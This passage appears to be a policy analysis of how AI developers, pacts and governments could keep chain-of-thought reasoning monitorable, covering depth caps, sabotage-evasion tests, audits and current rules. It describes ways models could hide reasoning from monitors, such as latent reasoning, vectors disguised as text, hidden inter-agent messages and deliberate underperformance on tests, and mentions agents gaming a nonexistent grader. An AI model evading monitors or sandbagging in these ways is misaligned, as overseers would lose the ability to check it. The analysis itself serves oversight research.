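The percentages follow from extreme assumptions about enmity and about how much a team gains by cutting corners, so they are not forecasts. The direction of the changes is more informative. With no information, doubling µ to 2 leads two teams to take full precautions, but five teams still run a 60 percent risk. A higher µ means skimping on safety gives less advantage relative to skill, much as a lower monitorability tax would. So a low tax that two developers could accept might be too high for five.

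More competitors also make a pact harder to keep. If each developer has a 90 percent chance of keeping its promise, and these chances are independent, two developers will both keep theirs 81 percent of the time, but five will all keep theirs only 59 percent of the time.

In the model, extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Under those conditions, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the paper's formula gives a risk of about 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. Adding developers to improve safety would still be unwise unless all these conditions held.

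When every team knows every other team's capability, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3, while a lead of 1 or more allows full precautions. A developer far ahead of its competitors can keep its models' reasoning readable and still win, but one barely ahead may feel that it can't.

The finding that more information makes the race more dangerous concerns information about capability, while the disclosures that would support a pact are about conduct, such as whether a developer still relies on readable reasoning. Armstrong and colleagues' model also leaves out agreements, since each team does what is best for itself given what the others do, and they note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust and reaching agreements. Disclosures would ideally show rivals that a developer has kept its promise without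 revealing how far ahead it is. The two kinds of information overlap, though, because details of an AI model's architecture can help a rival judge how capable it is, or copy it.

### Whether unreliable models restrain their owners

A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that teams need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. In the race model, by contrast, cutting safety always improves a team's chance of winning. Applied to the two-developer illustration, the objection means that monitoring is worth more to a developer than the 2 assumed there. If it were worth 5, a developer would keep its reasoning readable at a tax of 4 without any agreement.

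Some people at OpenAI, including Pachocki, expect that private benefit to grow. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, expects monitorability and control to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon, because the same small alignment flaw does more damage in a more capable model. A careless developer might face the same bottleneck if its customers or staff refused to rely on agents that nobody could check.

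This restraint works best against faults that are frequent and visible. A coding agent that often breaks its users' software will quickly lose those users. An agent that does excellent work for two years and then helps cause a serious accident will already have earned its owner two years of income, and the owner might never pay for more than a fraction of the damage. Customers also can't tell from good answers whether a model's reasoning is readable. This restraint therefore makes developers more likely to accept a small tax voluntarily, but it does less to protect the public from the rare disasters that account for much of the 20.

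Pachocki doesn't rely on self-interest either, though he heads research at a company that treats CoT monitoring as its main way of checking alignment. The September essay calls for turning companies' voluntary safety policies into widely mandated standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

The private benefit could also shrink as monitors find less in the CoT. Suppose the tax is 1.5 and monitoring is worth 2 to each developer, so both stay voluntarily. If the value of monitoring falls to 1, each developer gains 0.5 by leaving, but if both leave, each scores −2.5. They now need a pact to stay, even though the tax hasn't changed.

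## What a commitment would require and how it could be checked

A commitment to keep reasoning readable could restrict how developers design or train a model, or it could set how well monitors must perform on the finished model. Inspectors can check whether a design complies before training starts, but a model that complies may still become harder to monitor. A requirement for monitor performance would catch that decline, but inspectors can't apply it until the developer has paid for the model and is eager to release it. Companies, national governments and groups of countries would all face this choice.

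### Four possible rules and three hard cases

A commitment could cap opaque serial depth, which is the number of dependent steps a model can take between readable points. The cap would apply to any design. The most obvious rule, a ban on certain architectures, would need a list of designs, and any such list would have gaps. For example, a ban only on feeding the final vector back into the model would miss two methods that Sheffield and colleagues describe. One adds new tokens with no meaning in any human language, and the other blends several candidate words into a single input.

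Developers could instead promise not to train against the chain of thought (CoT), meaning they would never reward or penalize a model for what it writes there. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to its members is a weak version of this promise. A company could keep the promise with a model that had no CoT, so the promise is of little use without some limit on model design. A strict version would also forbid DeepSeek's reward for keeping the CoT in one language and the training that Anwar and colleagues used to make CoTs more informative.

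The last option is to require a result, such as monitors catching 95 percent of sabotage in a standard test, and let the developer decide how to achieve it. The table applies the four rules to three models that are hard to classify.

| Rule | 60-layer model looped twice | Ordinary model with 120 layers | Readable model whose no-CoT capability keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain architectures | Breaks the rule if the ban covers looping | Complies | Complies |
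| Cap on depth | Complies if its depth of 10,320 is under the cap | Same as the looped model | Complies while its design stays the same |
| Ban on training against the CoT | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Required test result | Depends on how well monitors do | Depends on how well monitors do | Breaks the rule once monitors miss too much |

A ban on looping would treat the first two models differently even though they have the same depth. It might prohibit the less worrying one, since a repeated layer is less useful than a new one. The best argument for being stricter about looping is Greenblatt's point that a developer may be able to add loops after training. A cap can account for this if it covers the largest number of loops at which the model still works well, not just the number in the released product.

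Only a commitment that requires a particular result would catch the model in the last column. If OpenAI's explanation of GPT-6 Astra is right, Astra is close to that case. The company says looping had no major effect on Astra's monitorability, which would mean that a rule about architecture would have prevented little of the decline.

### Setting a cap on depth

Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any company's secret model had more than twice the open-weight maximum of about 17,000. A cap of 34,000 would therefore probably allow every text-based model now in use. A latent chain of thought of 1,000 steps would be about 150 times that cap, so the exact number hardly matters for stopping extended latent reasoning.

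It matters much more for looping. Under a cap of 34,000, the 60-layer model could run all its layers six times, and under a cap of 17,000 it could still run them three times. To prevent a doubling of depth, the cap would have to be close to the depth of current models. That might not restrict developers much, because depth ordinarily takes years to double. Developers could also still build larger models, which aren't always deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters and 11,268 for a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion.

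Developers would also have to agree on how to calculate depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of the largest Gemma 3 model they examined as 11,662 by hand and 14,856 with an automatic calculator. Under a cap of 13,000, that model would pass by the first method and fail by the second. The calculator takes seconds, while working by hand can take hours.

Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated the same way. If the method overestimates both by a similar proportion, the errors largely cancel. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, whose architecture OpenAI has never published, so outsiders can't convert the comparison into a number. The comparison also leaves uncertain how much depth changed from OpenAI's previous models to Astra. If those models were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be two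 or three times as deep.

Someone would need the authority to make exceptions to a cap on depth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth for its number of layers because it does some long chains of very light calculation. Sheffield and colleagues attribute that high depth to a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3 also has a high depth for its number of layers, but they find the reason somewhat concerning. A cap without exceptions would penalize DeepSeek-V4-Pro for a harmless design.

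Some dangerous designs would raise depth only slightly. For example, AI agents could communicate without writing anything by sharing parts of the internal record that each keeps of its text. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to disclose separately whether their agents exchange messages or store memories in a form people can't read.

A company might also try to disguise latent reasoning as text. It could train a translator to turn each vector into a block of words and back again, so that every step passed through language. The words could then become an arbitrary code for the vectors. Such text fails Sheffield and colleagues' test of readability, but to detect the failure an inspector would have to know how the company had trained the translator, because a diagram of the finished network wouldn't be enough.

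### The dispute over judging results

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued for judging results in the 2026 post *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. Hubinger proposed that companies use a model internally only if it can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use any interpretability method the company uses in practice. A company could therefore pass with readable chains of thought, translations of the network's internal activity, or a technique that doesn't exist yet.

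In the tests Hubinger has in mind, a model tries to complete both an ordinary main task and a harmful side task while a monitor of similar capability watches. The tests measure whether the model could carry out sabotage without being caught, not whether it would choose to try.

Hubinger thinks latent reasoning and training against the CoT are bad almost entirely because they make sabotage easier to hide. People who defend these methods mostly believe oversight would still work, and the rule would let them prove it. A company that failed the test could improve its monitors or undo whatever had made the model harder to read.

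Hubinger thinks the trickiest part is deciding how hard testers should push a model to evade the monitor. Redwood Research describes four levels of pressure: a simple request, a carefully optimized prompt, some extra training in evasion, and heavy training. A monitor might catch a model every time at the lowest level and rarely at the highest. Some training is necessary because a model might deliberately do badly on the test. But almost any capable model might beat a particular monitor after enough practice, so a rule that allowed unlimited training could block everything. Hubinger would apply about as much pressure to evade monitors as the model faces in its real training.

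A commenter tentatively preferred this proposal to no commitment, but thought a rule against latent architectures would be easier to uphold. Disputes about whether a test was fair would come after staff had spent months on a model and the company had strong reasons to use it, and they would recur with each new model. Retraining is extremely expensive, so the commenter expected companies to try partial fixes, such as a little extra training, and then argue about whether those had worked.

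The same commenter pointed out that sabotage tests cover only behaviour testers already know to look for. The Hugging Face incident supports this. The investigators learned from the CoTs that the agents were trying to satisfy a grader that didn't exist, and probably no one would have written a test for that.

One good argument for waiting, raised in the discussion, was that a company may be more willing to drop a new design once it has clear evidence that the design harms monitoring than while the danger is only theoretical. The commenter answered that clear evidence might come too late, because a new architecture might make no-CoT capability grow faster with each generation without raising it immediately. Suppose an ordinary model and a latent one can both do 10 minutes' worth of human work without a CoT, and this figure doubles with each ordinary generation and triples with each latent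 one. The next models will be at 20 and 30 minutes, which current tests can't reliably tell apart, since the outside estimate for Astra ranged from 8 minutes to an hour. Two generations later the figures would be 80 and 270 minutes, but by then the company might depend on the new design.

Other participants disagreed about which rule would be easier to write. One thought "neuralese" and "monitorability" were too vague for binding rules and preferred Hubinger's test because it would limit whatever made models harder to monitor. Another distinguished the gradual drift of ordinary models' reasoning from architectures with no limit on serial depth. This commenter saw only about a 25 percent chance that such architectures would become a problem, but thought they could quickly become much more dangerous. The commenter also thought a ban on them was feasible because they could be defined precisely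 in mathematical terms.

OpenAI's decision to release Astra despite its lower monitorability supports the commenter's worry about timing. But the case also shows the limits of an architecture rule, so developers need both kinds of rule, as the commenter also suggested. A cap on depth would stop a sudden move to latent reasoning, and tests would track the slower decline in monitorability.

Redwood Research wants companies to publish a policy that identifies suspect architectures and states what evidence would show that one of them hadn't reduced monitorability. A company would then have to choose its standard before it had a finished model to defend. Davies and Bearman report that Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind have made a similar proposal, under which a developer that departs from CoT would have to show that monitorability hadn't suffered.

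### What the available tests can measure

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes the measures that need the fewest resources. A language model scores a chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is how easily the person who set the task could follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. A chain of thought written in a different language from the question can score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if no steps are missing.

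The researchers score a CoT only when the model answers a difficult problem correctly. If a problem is too easy, the model may not need its CoT, and if the answer is wrong, a confusing CoT may only show that the model was confused. They checked the method by deliberately damaging good CoTs. Encoding the text or replacing words with nonsense lowered legibility scores, and removing an important step lowered coverage scores.

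Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged between 97.3 and 99.9 percent of the maximum for legibility and between 95.3 and 99.4 percent for coverage. Scores this high are useful mainly as a baseline for detecting later declines. Coverage might fall as a model learns to skip written steps, so tracking it would help with the last column of the earlier table. But testers would have to keep finding harder problems, because as a model gets better at solving problems without a chain of thought, it eventually doesn't need to write anything for the old ones.

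A CoT could also get full marks on both measures while leaving out a plan to cheat. Emmons and colleagues present the scores as a measure of how models reason by default and recommend separate tests for models that try to evade monitors. Legally requiring high legibility could do harm, because it would tempt developers to train models to write clean-looking CoTs.

OpenAI has released a more demanding set of tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The release includes most of the datasets from the company's 2025 evaluations and code for calculating the scores, but not the tests that rely on private or restricted data. Outsiders with access to a model's CoT can now repeat much of OpenAI's work, though a developer could also train a model on the published tasks. OpenAI promised to report results for future frontier reasoning models for as long as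 CoT monitorability remains an important layer of its safety strategy, so it could end the commitment by changing that strategy.

Guan and colleagues also corrected a result that would have caused problems under a binding rule. The monitor's score appeared to fall late in a training run on a test that uses a hint to encourage a particular wrong answer. By then the model had mostly stopped following the hint, and many of the remaining errors were ordinary mistakes, so there was nothing in the CoT to find. A stricter method for excluding chance effects left too few valid cases to report a score after about step 600.

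A company bound by the old score might have had to hold back a model because of statistical noise. Under the corrected method, it would have had no score to compare with the requirement. A rule based on results therefore has to specify what happens when a test stops working, and the developer shouldn't be the only one to decide that it has.

Davies and Bearman propose that developers disclose a standard set of indicators instead of having to reach a fixed score. In the version presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2026, they listed four indicators (naturalness, faithfulness, detection and uplift) and also recommended giving outsiders access to CoTs. In November they made that access a separate indicator, which also covers details of the architecture. The table shows what each indicator involves and what they found when they audited disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and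 Google DeepMind.

| Indicator | What a developer would provide | Current disclosure by the three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw CoTs and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | Partial at all three |
| Naturalness | A legibility score from 0 to 4 | Partial at all three |
| Faithfulness | Results of tests for invented reasons, text that does no real work, and hidden codes | Partial at all three |
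| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past monitors | Partial at all three |
| Uplift | How much better monitors do with the CoT than with actions alone | Full at all three |

Even when the companies fully disclose uplift, their results aren't comparable, because they use different tasks and measures. Davies and Bearman deliberately don't prescribe particular tests, which makes the indicators harder to game and lets developers adopt better methods as they appear. But it also lets a company choose a test on which its model does well.

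They chose the indicators from 21 candidates, scoring each from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how informative it is and how easily an outsider could verify it. They did the scoring themselves, so small differences mean little, but training pressure on the CoT shows a large one. It got a 5 for how much it reveals about monitorability and a 1 for external verification, where the details of a model's architecture got a 3. A ban on training against the CoT would therefore cover one of the best-documented causes of hidden reasoning, but outsiders would find it very hard to check from public information.

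### Checking a secret architecture

Delaney and colleagues think verification would be necessary whether companies, a government or several countries made the rules, and they urge governments to start developing ways to do it now. A company's architecture is a valuable secret, so inspectors would need to find out how deep a model is without exposing its design. Anthropic says it would generally try to share architectural information with outside evaluators if it is highly relevant to assessing risk, but Davies and Bearman also quote its warning that such information "presents a high risk of inadvertent leaks".

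The table lists five methods that follow from proposals by Redwood Research and by Davies and Bearman, and from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator.

| Method | What it could reveal | How it could miss a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading raw CoTs | Whether the model still reasons in text that people can follow | The model may write text and pass vectors along as well |
| Running a depth calculator on the company's code | An upper limit on depth, without publishing the design | The company may supply code for a different model |
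| Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers | Whether the company's claims match what its engineers know | Few people may know the full design, and they may keep quiet |
| Testing the model without a CoT | Whether unwritten reasoning has grown faster than overall capability | The model may underperform, or training may explain the growth |
| Reviewing research spending and staffing | Whether the company is investing in latent reasoning | The company may describe the work as something else |

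Access to CoTs is the easiest method to arrange. METR has received raw CoTs from several developers for a pilot assessment of their internal models, and Google DeepMind has said it may grant similar access. But inspectors would learn little about a secret architecture this way. The vector-feedback model that Wang and colleagues built writes ordinary text, so an inspector who read its CoT might notice only that it was somewhat short. Davies and Bearman added architectural details to their first indicator for this reason.

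The depth calculator would give the most precise answer. An inspector could run it on the company's premises and take away only the result. The calculator works with one programming framework and doesn't support every operation, so someone might have to extend it for an unusual design. The inspector would also need evidence that the code belonged to the model the company used.

Redwood Research believes that outsiders could verify a company's depth reports without seeing any architecture. They would interview employees, who could also tell them in confidence if a report was false. This would reveal fewer secrets than inspecting the architecture, but it depends on employees being willing to talk. It would work best in a large company, where many engineers have to know roughly how the model works to train and run it.

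Redwood would apply these checks to every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. If companies had to report only on released products, one could develop a latent-reasoning model for years without disclosing it. Testing without a CoT is a useful check on the other methods because it measures what the model can do and doesn't rely on the company's account of its design. An unexpected rise in performance without a CoT would not prove that the architecture had changed, but it would give inspectors a reason to ask whether it had.

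### Breaking a rule by accident

Anthropic's experience suggests that inspectors should look for mistakes as well as lies. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three cases. With Claude Opus 4, staff seem to have been unclear about whether they were supposed to avoid training against the chain of thought (CoT). Later, a technical error in fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of training, exposed Claude Opus 4.6's CoTs to the system that scored its work. Another error exposed about 8 percent of the CoTs in training for Claude Mythos Preview. It also affected Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic didn't notice it for a long time.

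Redwood suggests two checks that would probably have caught the larger error. One is to read exactly what the scoring system received in 100 random training episodes. If 8 percent of episodes contained the error, the chance of missing it would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have only about a 1 percent chance of finding an error that affected 0.01 percent of episodes. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require reading about 30,000 episodes.

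The other check works at a larger scale. A program alters the CoT in a training episode, leaves everything else the same and scores the episode again. If the score changes by more than random variation would explain, the scoring system probably takes the CoT as input. An inspector inside a company could run this test without learning anything about the model's architecture. Training pressure on the CoT may be almost impossible to verify from published documents, but much easier to check with that access.

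Neither check takes much work. Redwood guesses that it would have taken one person a few hours to find the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and about two weeks of work to build a fairly reliable process for preventing such errors. A commitment could require checks like these before each large training run, instead of relying on a promise not to train against the CoT.

The mistakes may not have changed Anthropic's models much. Greenblatt guesses that their CoTs reveal considerably less than those of OpenAI's models, but he thinks the mistakes are not the main reason. Anthropic's models don't separate thinking sharply from answering, so training their answers probably also affects their reasoning. If so, a company could fully comply with a ban on training against the CoT and still end up with less informative CoTs. Only tests of the finished model would reveal this.

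An accidental breach is also hard to undo. Anthropic could fix the scoring system for its next model, but it would have had to repeat much of the training to remove the effects from Mythos Preview. If it used that model's chains of thought to start training a successor, the successor could inherit some of its habits. Outsiders know about these errors only because Anthropic reported them. A rule that punished every admitted mistake as severely as deliberate cheating would give the next company a reason to hide its mistakes.

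## What companies and national governments can do

If the leading companies acted together, they could probably keep reasoning readable as long as doing so multiplied their training compute by somewhat less than 2. The highest figure from experiments on small models, about 1.7, is just within that limit. A national government could sustain a larger tax, because a law also binds companies that would refuse to join a pact. But as of early December 2026, the leading developers do not appear to have jointly promised to keep reasoning readable, and none of the main US or European rules clearly requires it.

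### What companies have promised

The Frontier Model Forum made four recommendations to developers in January 2026:

- Develop standard tests of monitorability and, once these exist, report the results for each model.
- All else equal, avoid training chains of thought (CoTs) to "look nice".
- All else equal, prefer architectures that need a CoT for long serial reasoning, until other methods of reading a model give similar insight.
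- Treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

As an example of the last recommendation, the Forum describes a change that a developer might reject because it would make a model slightly more capable but its CoT much less legible. That is an easy case, because the gain is so small. The Forum also warns that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. For example, process supervision, which rewards a model for good reasoning steps as well as good answers, might improve safety even if it made the CoT less informative.

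The Forum chose not to recommend that companies publish raw CoTs, because publishing them would give companies a reason to tidy up what their models write. If the CoTs stay private, outsiders will mostly need confidential access to read them.

OpenAI made a more definite promise in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. As The Stack reported, it said it would not let monitoring get worse past a certain point unless it had found new ways to show "alignment generalization", meaning that a model's good behaviour carries over to situations unlike its training. OpenAI hasn't said where that point is or what evidence would justify going past it.

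Measuring such a limit against a fixed model would also prevent small losses from building up across models. Suppose monitors catch 95 percent of misbehaviour today, and a company instead lets each new model lose 5 percent of its predecessor's rate. After five models, the monitors would catch only 74 percent.

OpenAI has also tightened its own practices. According to OpenAI, it now monitors all internal use of Astra models that involves tools, and the system alerts staff who can stop the work. Astra models must also pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use them widely as coding agents. These measures protect OpenAI from its own agents, so it has a reason to adopt them whatever other companies do.

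Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a limit like OpenAI's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment first published in 2023 and updated in February 2026, adds safeguards when models reach certain levels of capability. But two equally capable models can reason in very different ways, so a capability threshold doesn't by itself protect readable reasoning. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who work at Google DeepMind, have proposed that developers should have to justify any move away from CoT, but their proposal doesn't bind the company.

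Forkast, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind are exploring designs similar to Astra's. The account is second-hand, and companies explore many designs they never use.

### Calls for a joint commitment

Reports that Astra loops led several researchers to call for a shared commitment among companies. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that the day a leading company trained a large recurrent model, or any other model that monitors couldn't follow, would be "one of the darkest in the current AI era". Korbak wanted the companies to commit jointly to never training one. Jasmine Wang called for a commitment or standard across companies to avoid neuralese.

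Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to take on setting up an industry-wide standard. Kokotajlo thought this would require careful technical specifications as well as political will. Micah Carroll of OpenAI also wanted shared limits, but warned that agreeing on acceptable ones would be difficult and that there might not be much time.

In his September essay, Pachocki argues that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards.

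Two developments in September could lead to a joint commitment. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, describes talks about a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees US brokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The body would test advanced models before release and could include monitorability in its tests.

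The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority is a private organisation, but US law requires most brokerage firms to join it, so a firm can't escape its rules by resigning. The new AI standards body might lack that legal backing. If membership were voluntary, the company with the most to gain from latent reasoning could leave.

The other development was the White House accord of September 29, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It seems to be the only joint safety pledge by leading developers since Astra's release, and its four commitments don't mention readable reasoning. But the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They could use those meetings to negotiate a limit.

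### What stands in the way of a pact

Developers don't agree on what would count as breaking such a promise. When Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, first heard about Astra's design, he thought OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth then reassured some of the other critics. Many researchers evidently believed the industry had a red line, but the companies had never defined it.

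A precise promise is also riskier for the company that makes it. Huamani and Chan noted in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading towards potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI had said it wouldn't go public this year. A company that had promised never to use a cheaper design would have to tell investors about the promise, and they could see exactly when the company broke it.

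Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree not to use a cheaper technology may keep their costs and prices higher. Good intentions aren't necessarily a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that the ban protected public safety.

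A pact on monitorability would be easier to defend, because it would set a technical standard and leave companies free to compete on price. But lawyers can't be sure how a court would rule. Companies could instead publish similar promises separately, though a court might still find that they had coordinated. It would be safer for a government to write the standard or give the companies a legal exemption.

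Even a lawful pact would not bind developers that refused to sign. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House accord. Nor did Mistral of France or DeepSeek of China, whose models Third Way, a US think tank, lists as frontier models. If one of these developers adopted a cheaper design with unreadable reasoning, it could overtake the pact's members.

Reversing the earlier conversion from multipliers to months gives the largest multiplier the members can bear for a given lead over the nearest outsider:

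largest multiplier = r^(lead in months ÷ 12)

Here r is the yearly improvement in training efficiency. The table shows the largest multiplier at which an outsider that switched designs would still be behind the members if it had as much compute as they do.

| Lead over the nearest outsider | If efficiency improves 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
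| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| 12 months | 3 | 6 | 10 |

About four months separated the ten best models in late 2025. If the nearest outsider were four months behind and efficiency improved sixfold a year, the members would keep their lead at any multiplier below about 1.8, so at 1.7 they would be only just ahead. At a multiplier of 10, the gain that safety researchers guessed in the 2025 survey, they would need a lead of more than 15 months.

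These limits are probably a little too strict, because an outsider would need time to make a new design work and the leading companies may have more compute. But even if a pact's members stay ahead of outsiders, they could still leave it. In the earlier two-developer illustration, the pact failed once the tax was greater than the private benefit of monitoring plus the harm each developer suffered when its rival left.

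The remaining danger is that a company leaves a pact because it wrongly thinks a rival already has. Carroll said it would be "incredibly stupid" to start a race because of a false belief that OpenAI was using neuralese. Pachocki's quick denial helped prevent that, but another company might answer more slowly or be harder to believe. The unconfirmed reports about Anthropic and Google DeepMind could cause similar suspicion. Members of a pact could agree in advance that any of them may ask for an independent check, and that all will keep their promises until the result is in.

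### Audits instead of public argument

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had joined OpenAI, thought the argument over Astra showed why such checks should be required by law. People were trying to settle a complicated technical question on social media with almost no reliable information. He compared this to arguing online about a public company's finances instead of relying on audited accounts. He wanted independent, safety-minded experts to examine the architectural decisions of OpenAI and its rivals, and to be free to tell the government and the public what they thought.

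Audits would also deal with a problem that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI raised during the same argument. When the press reveals how a leading model works, other developers can copy the technique, so Achiam thought such disclosures should require an extraordinary public interest. An auditor could confirm that a model's depth was within a limit without revealing how the company built it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher in AI governance, agreed that audits were badly needed, but he said they would have to be continuous and prompt, and auditors would need deep access and perhaps a lot of computing power. Until such audits existed, he expected the heated arguments to continue, some of them ill-informed even when made in good faith.

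Others replied that companies can't wait for legislation. The US government doesn't seem to have an agency able to do this work and isn't moving quickly to create one, so voluntary steps have to come first. On this view, the outcry over Astra was a crude way of enforcing a sensible taboo. The outcry led OpenAI to disclose Astra's approximate depth within hours. Some critics pointed out that OpenAI had worked against regulation before Ball arrived, though by mid-September it was backing a federal bill on frontier AI, according to Rubio-Licht.

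The two positions are compatible. Companies can hire auditors before a law requires it, and the experience would help legislators decide what to require. But without a law, companies can't stop a rival from refusing an audit or dismissing an auditor who reaches an unwelcome conclusion.

Redwood Research has described a possible monitorability audit in which outside experts would see a company's unredacted test results, run their own experiments, and publish their findings with trade secrets removed. Audits would take place about every six months, and perhaps also whenever a new architecture or training method greatly increased a model's opaque serial depth.

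The experts would start with real cases of misbehaviour. For each one, they would check whether the CoT spelled out the model's decision and plan, and look for the largest step of reasoning that the model hadn't written down. They would also check whether a weaker but more trusted model would have noticed the problem from the CoT.

A more demanding exercise is an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and a second team, which isn't told what the fault is, has to work out what the model does wrong, when it does it, what motivates the behavior and what kind of training caused it. If the auditors did much worse with a new architecture than with an old one, the company would have good evidence that the new design was harder to oversee.

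### What governments could require

Before passing any law, a government can choose to buy AI services only from companies whose models meet a monitorability standard. If meeting the standard has a net cost of $35 million a year, a company that makes $50 million a year in profit from government contracts will comply, but one that makes $10 million will give up the contracts.

The company might also supply the government with a readable model and use an unreadable one for everything else. To prevent this, the contract would have to cover all of the company's advanced models, including those it uses only internally. Procurement can therefore support a small tax, especially at companies that rely on government business, but has little influence on those that don't.

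Reporting rules require a developer to reveal how monitorable its models are, but not to keep them monitorable. This is a small burden even if the monitorability tax is large, so Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers publish the results of monitorability evaluations in any case. A regulator could also make every company use the same tests. Reports can reassure rivals and warn customers, but a company that gains enough from an unreadable model can publish a poor result and continue anyway.

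A mandatory standard removes that option, provided the penalty is large enough. If a company would save $35 million a year by secretly switching to latent reasoning, and inspectors have a one in four chance of finding out, the fine must be more than $140 million to make the switch unprofitable. If better inspections raised the chance of detection to 70 percent, a fine of just over $50 million would be enough. A government could also forbid the company to sell the model, which would be a much greater threat to a company that had spent billions developing it.

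Auditors would provide much of that chance of detection, but the companies they inspect would usually pay them. An auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A government could reduce this incentive by choosing the auditors or requiring companies to change them every few years. It could also have auditors report to a regulator as well as to the company's board.

### What current rules require

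The White House accord comes closest to a national system of audits in the United States. It has four layers:

- Each company must have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team must check that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor must check them too.
- A committee of independent board members must oversee the process and make sure the company fixes any problems.

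The six companies have since agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

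The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord leaves open the possibility of making the commitments law later, but Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is sticking to self-regulation for now.

The accord could still help protect readable reasoning. It calls for auditors to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. OpenAI's monitoring relies heavily on CoT, so an auditor could reasonably ask whether it would still work on a less readable model. Whether an auditor could object depends on the standards that each company writes for itself in January, which could set a minimum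 level of monitorability or leave the subject out.

The federal government has also intervened more directly. Tech Policy Press describes a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government can therefore delay a model without a new law. But it hasn't published the framework it uses to review models, so outsiders can't tell whether monitorability plays any part.

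California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are binding laws that, according to Third Way's summary, protect whistleblowers and require developers to report incidents and publish transparency reports with risk assessments. A developer might have to discuss a loss of monitorability in such an assessment, but it wouldn't have to reverse the loss. Whistleblower protection may be more useful here, because a company's engineers would be among the first to know about a change of architecture.

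California's law also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If OpenAI put a specific limit on monitorability into its framework, its voluntary promise would become a legal duty. But the law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, far less than a company might save by switching designs.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses monitorability more directly. Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the code turns the 2025 request for developers to evaluate and report monitorability into a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. The regulator would learn about a decline from the developer's model report instead of from the press. But a developer can file an accurate report on a model that has become very hard to monitor. Signing the code is also voluntary,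 although companies that don't sign must show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The AI Act also requires logging for high-risk systems, such as those that serve as safety components of products. The Stack suggests that Astra's lower monitorability may be an obstacle for European organisations that want to use it. That may be true in practice, but a log doesn't have to contain a model's reasons, so a system that reasoned in vectors could record everything it did without leaving a readable account of why.

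The table shows what each of these measures would probably mean for a developer that switched its next model to latent reasoning.

| Measure | Is it binding? | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's recommendations | No | Treat the loss of monitorability as a significant drawback |
| OpenAI's pledge in the Astra system card | Only on OpenAI, by its own choice | Find new ways to demonstrate alignment if the loss went past OpenAI's limit |
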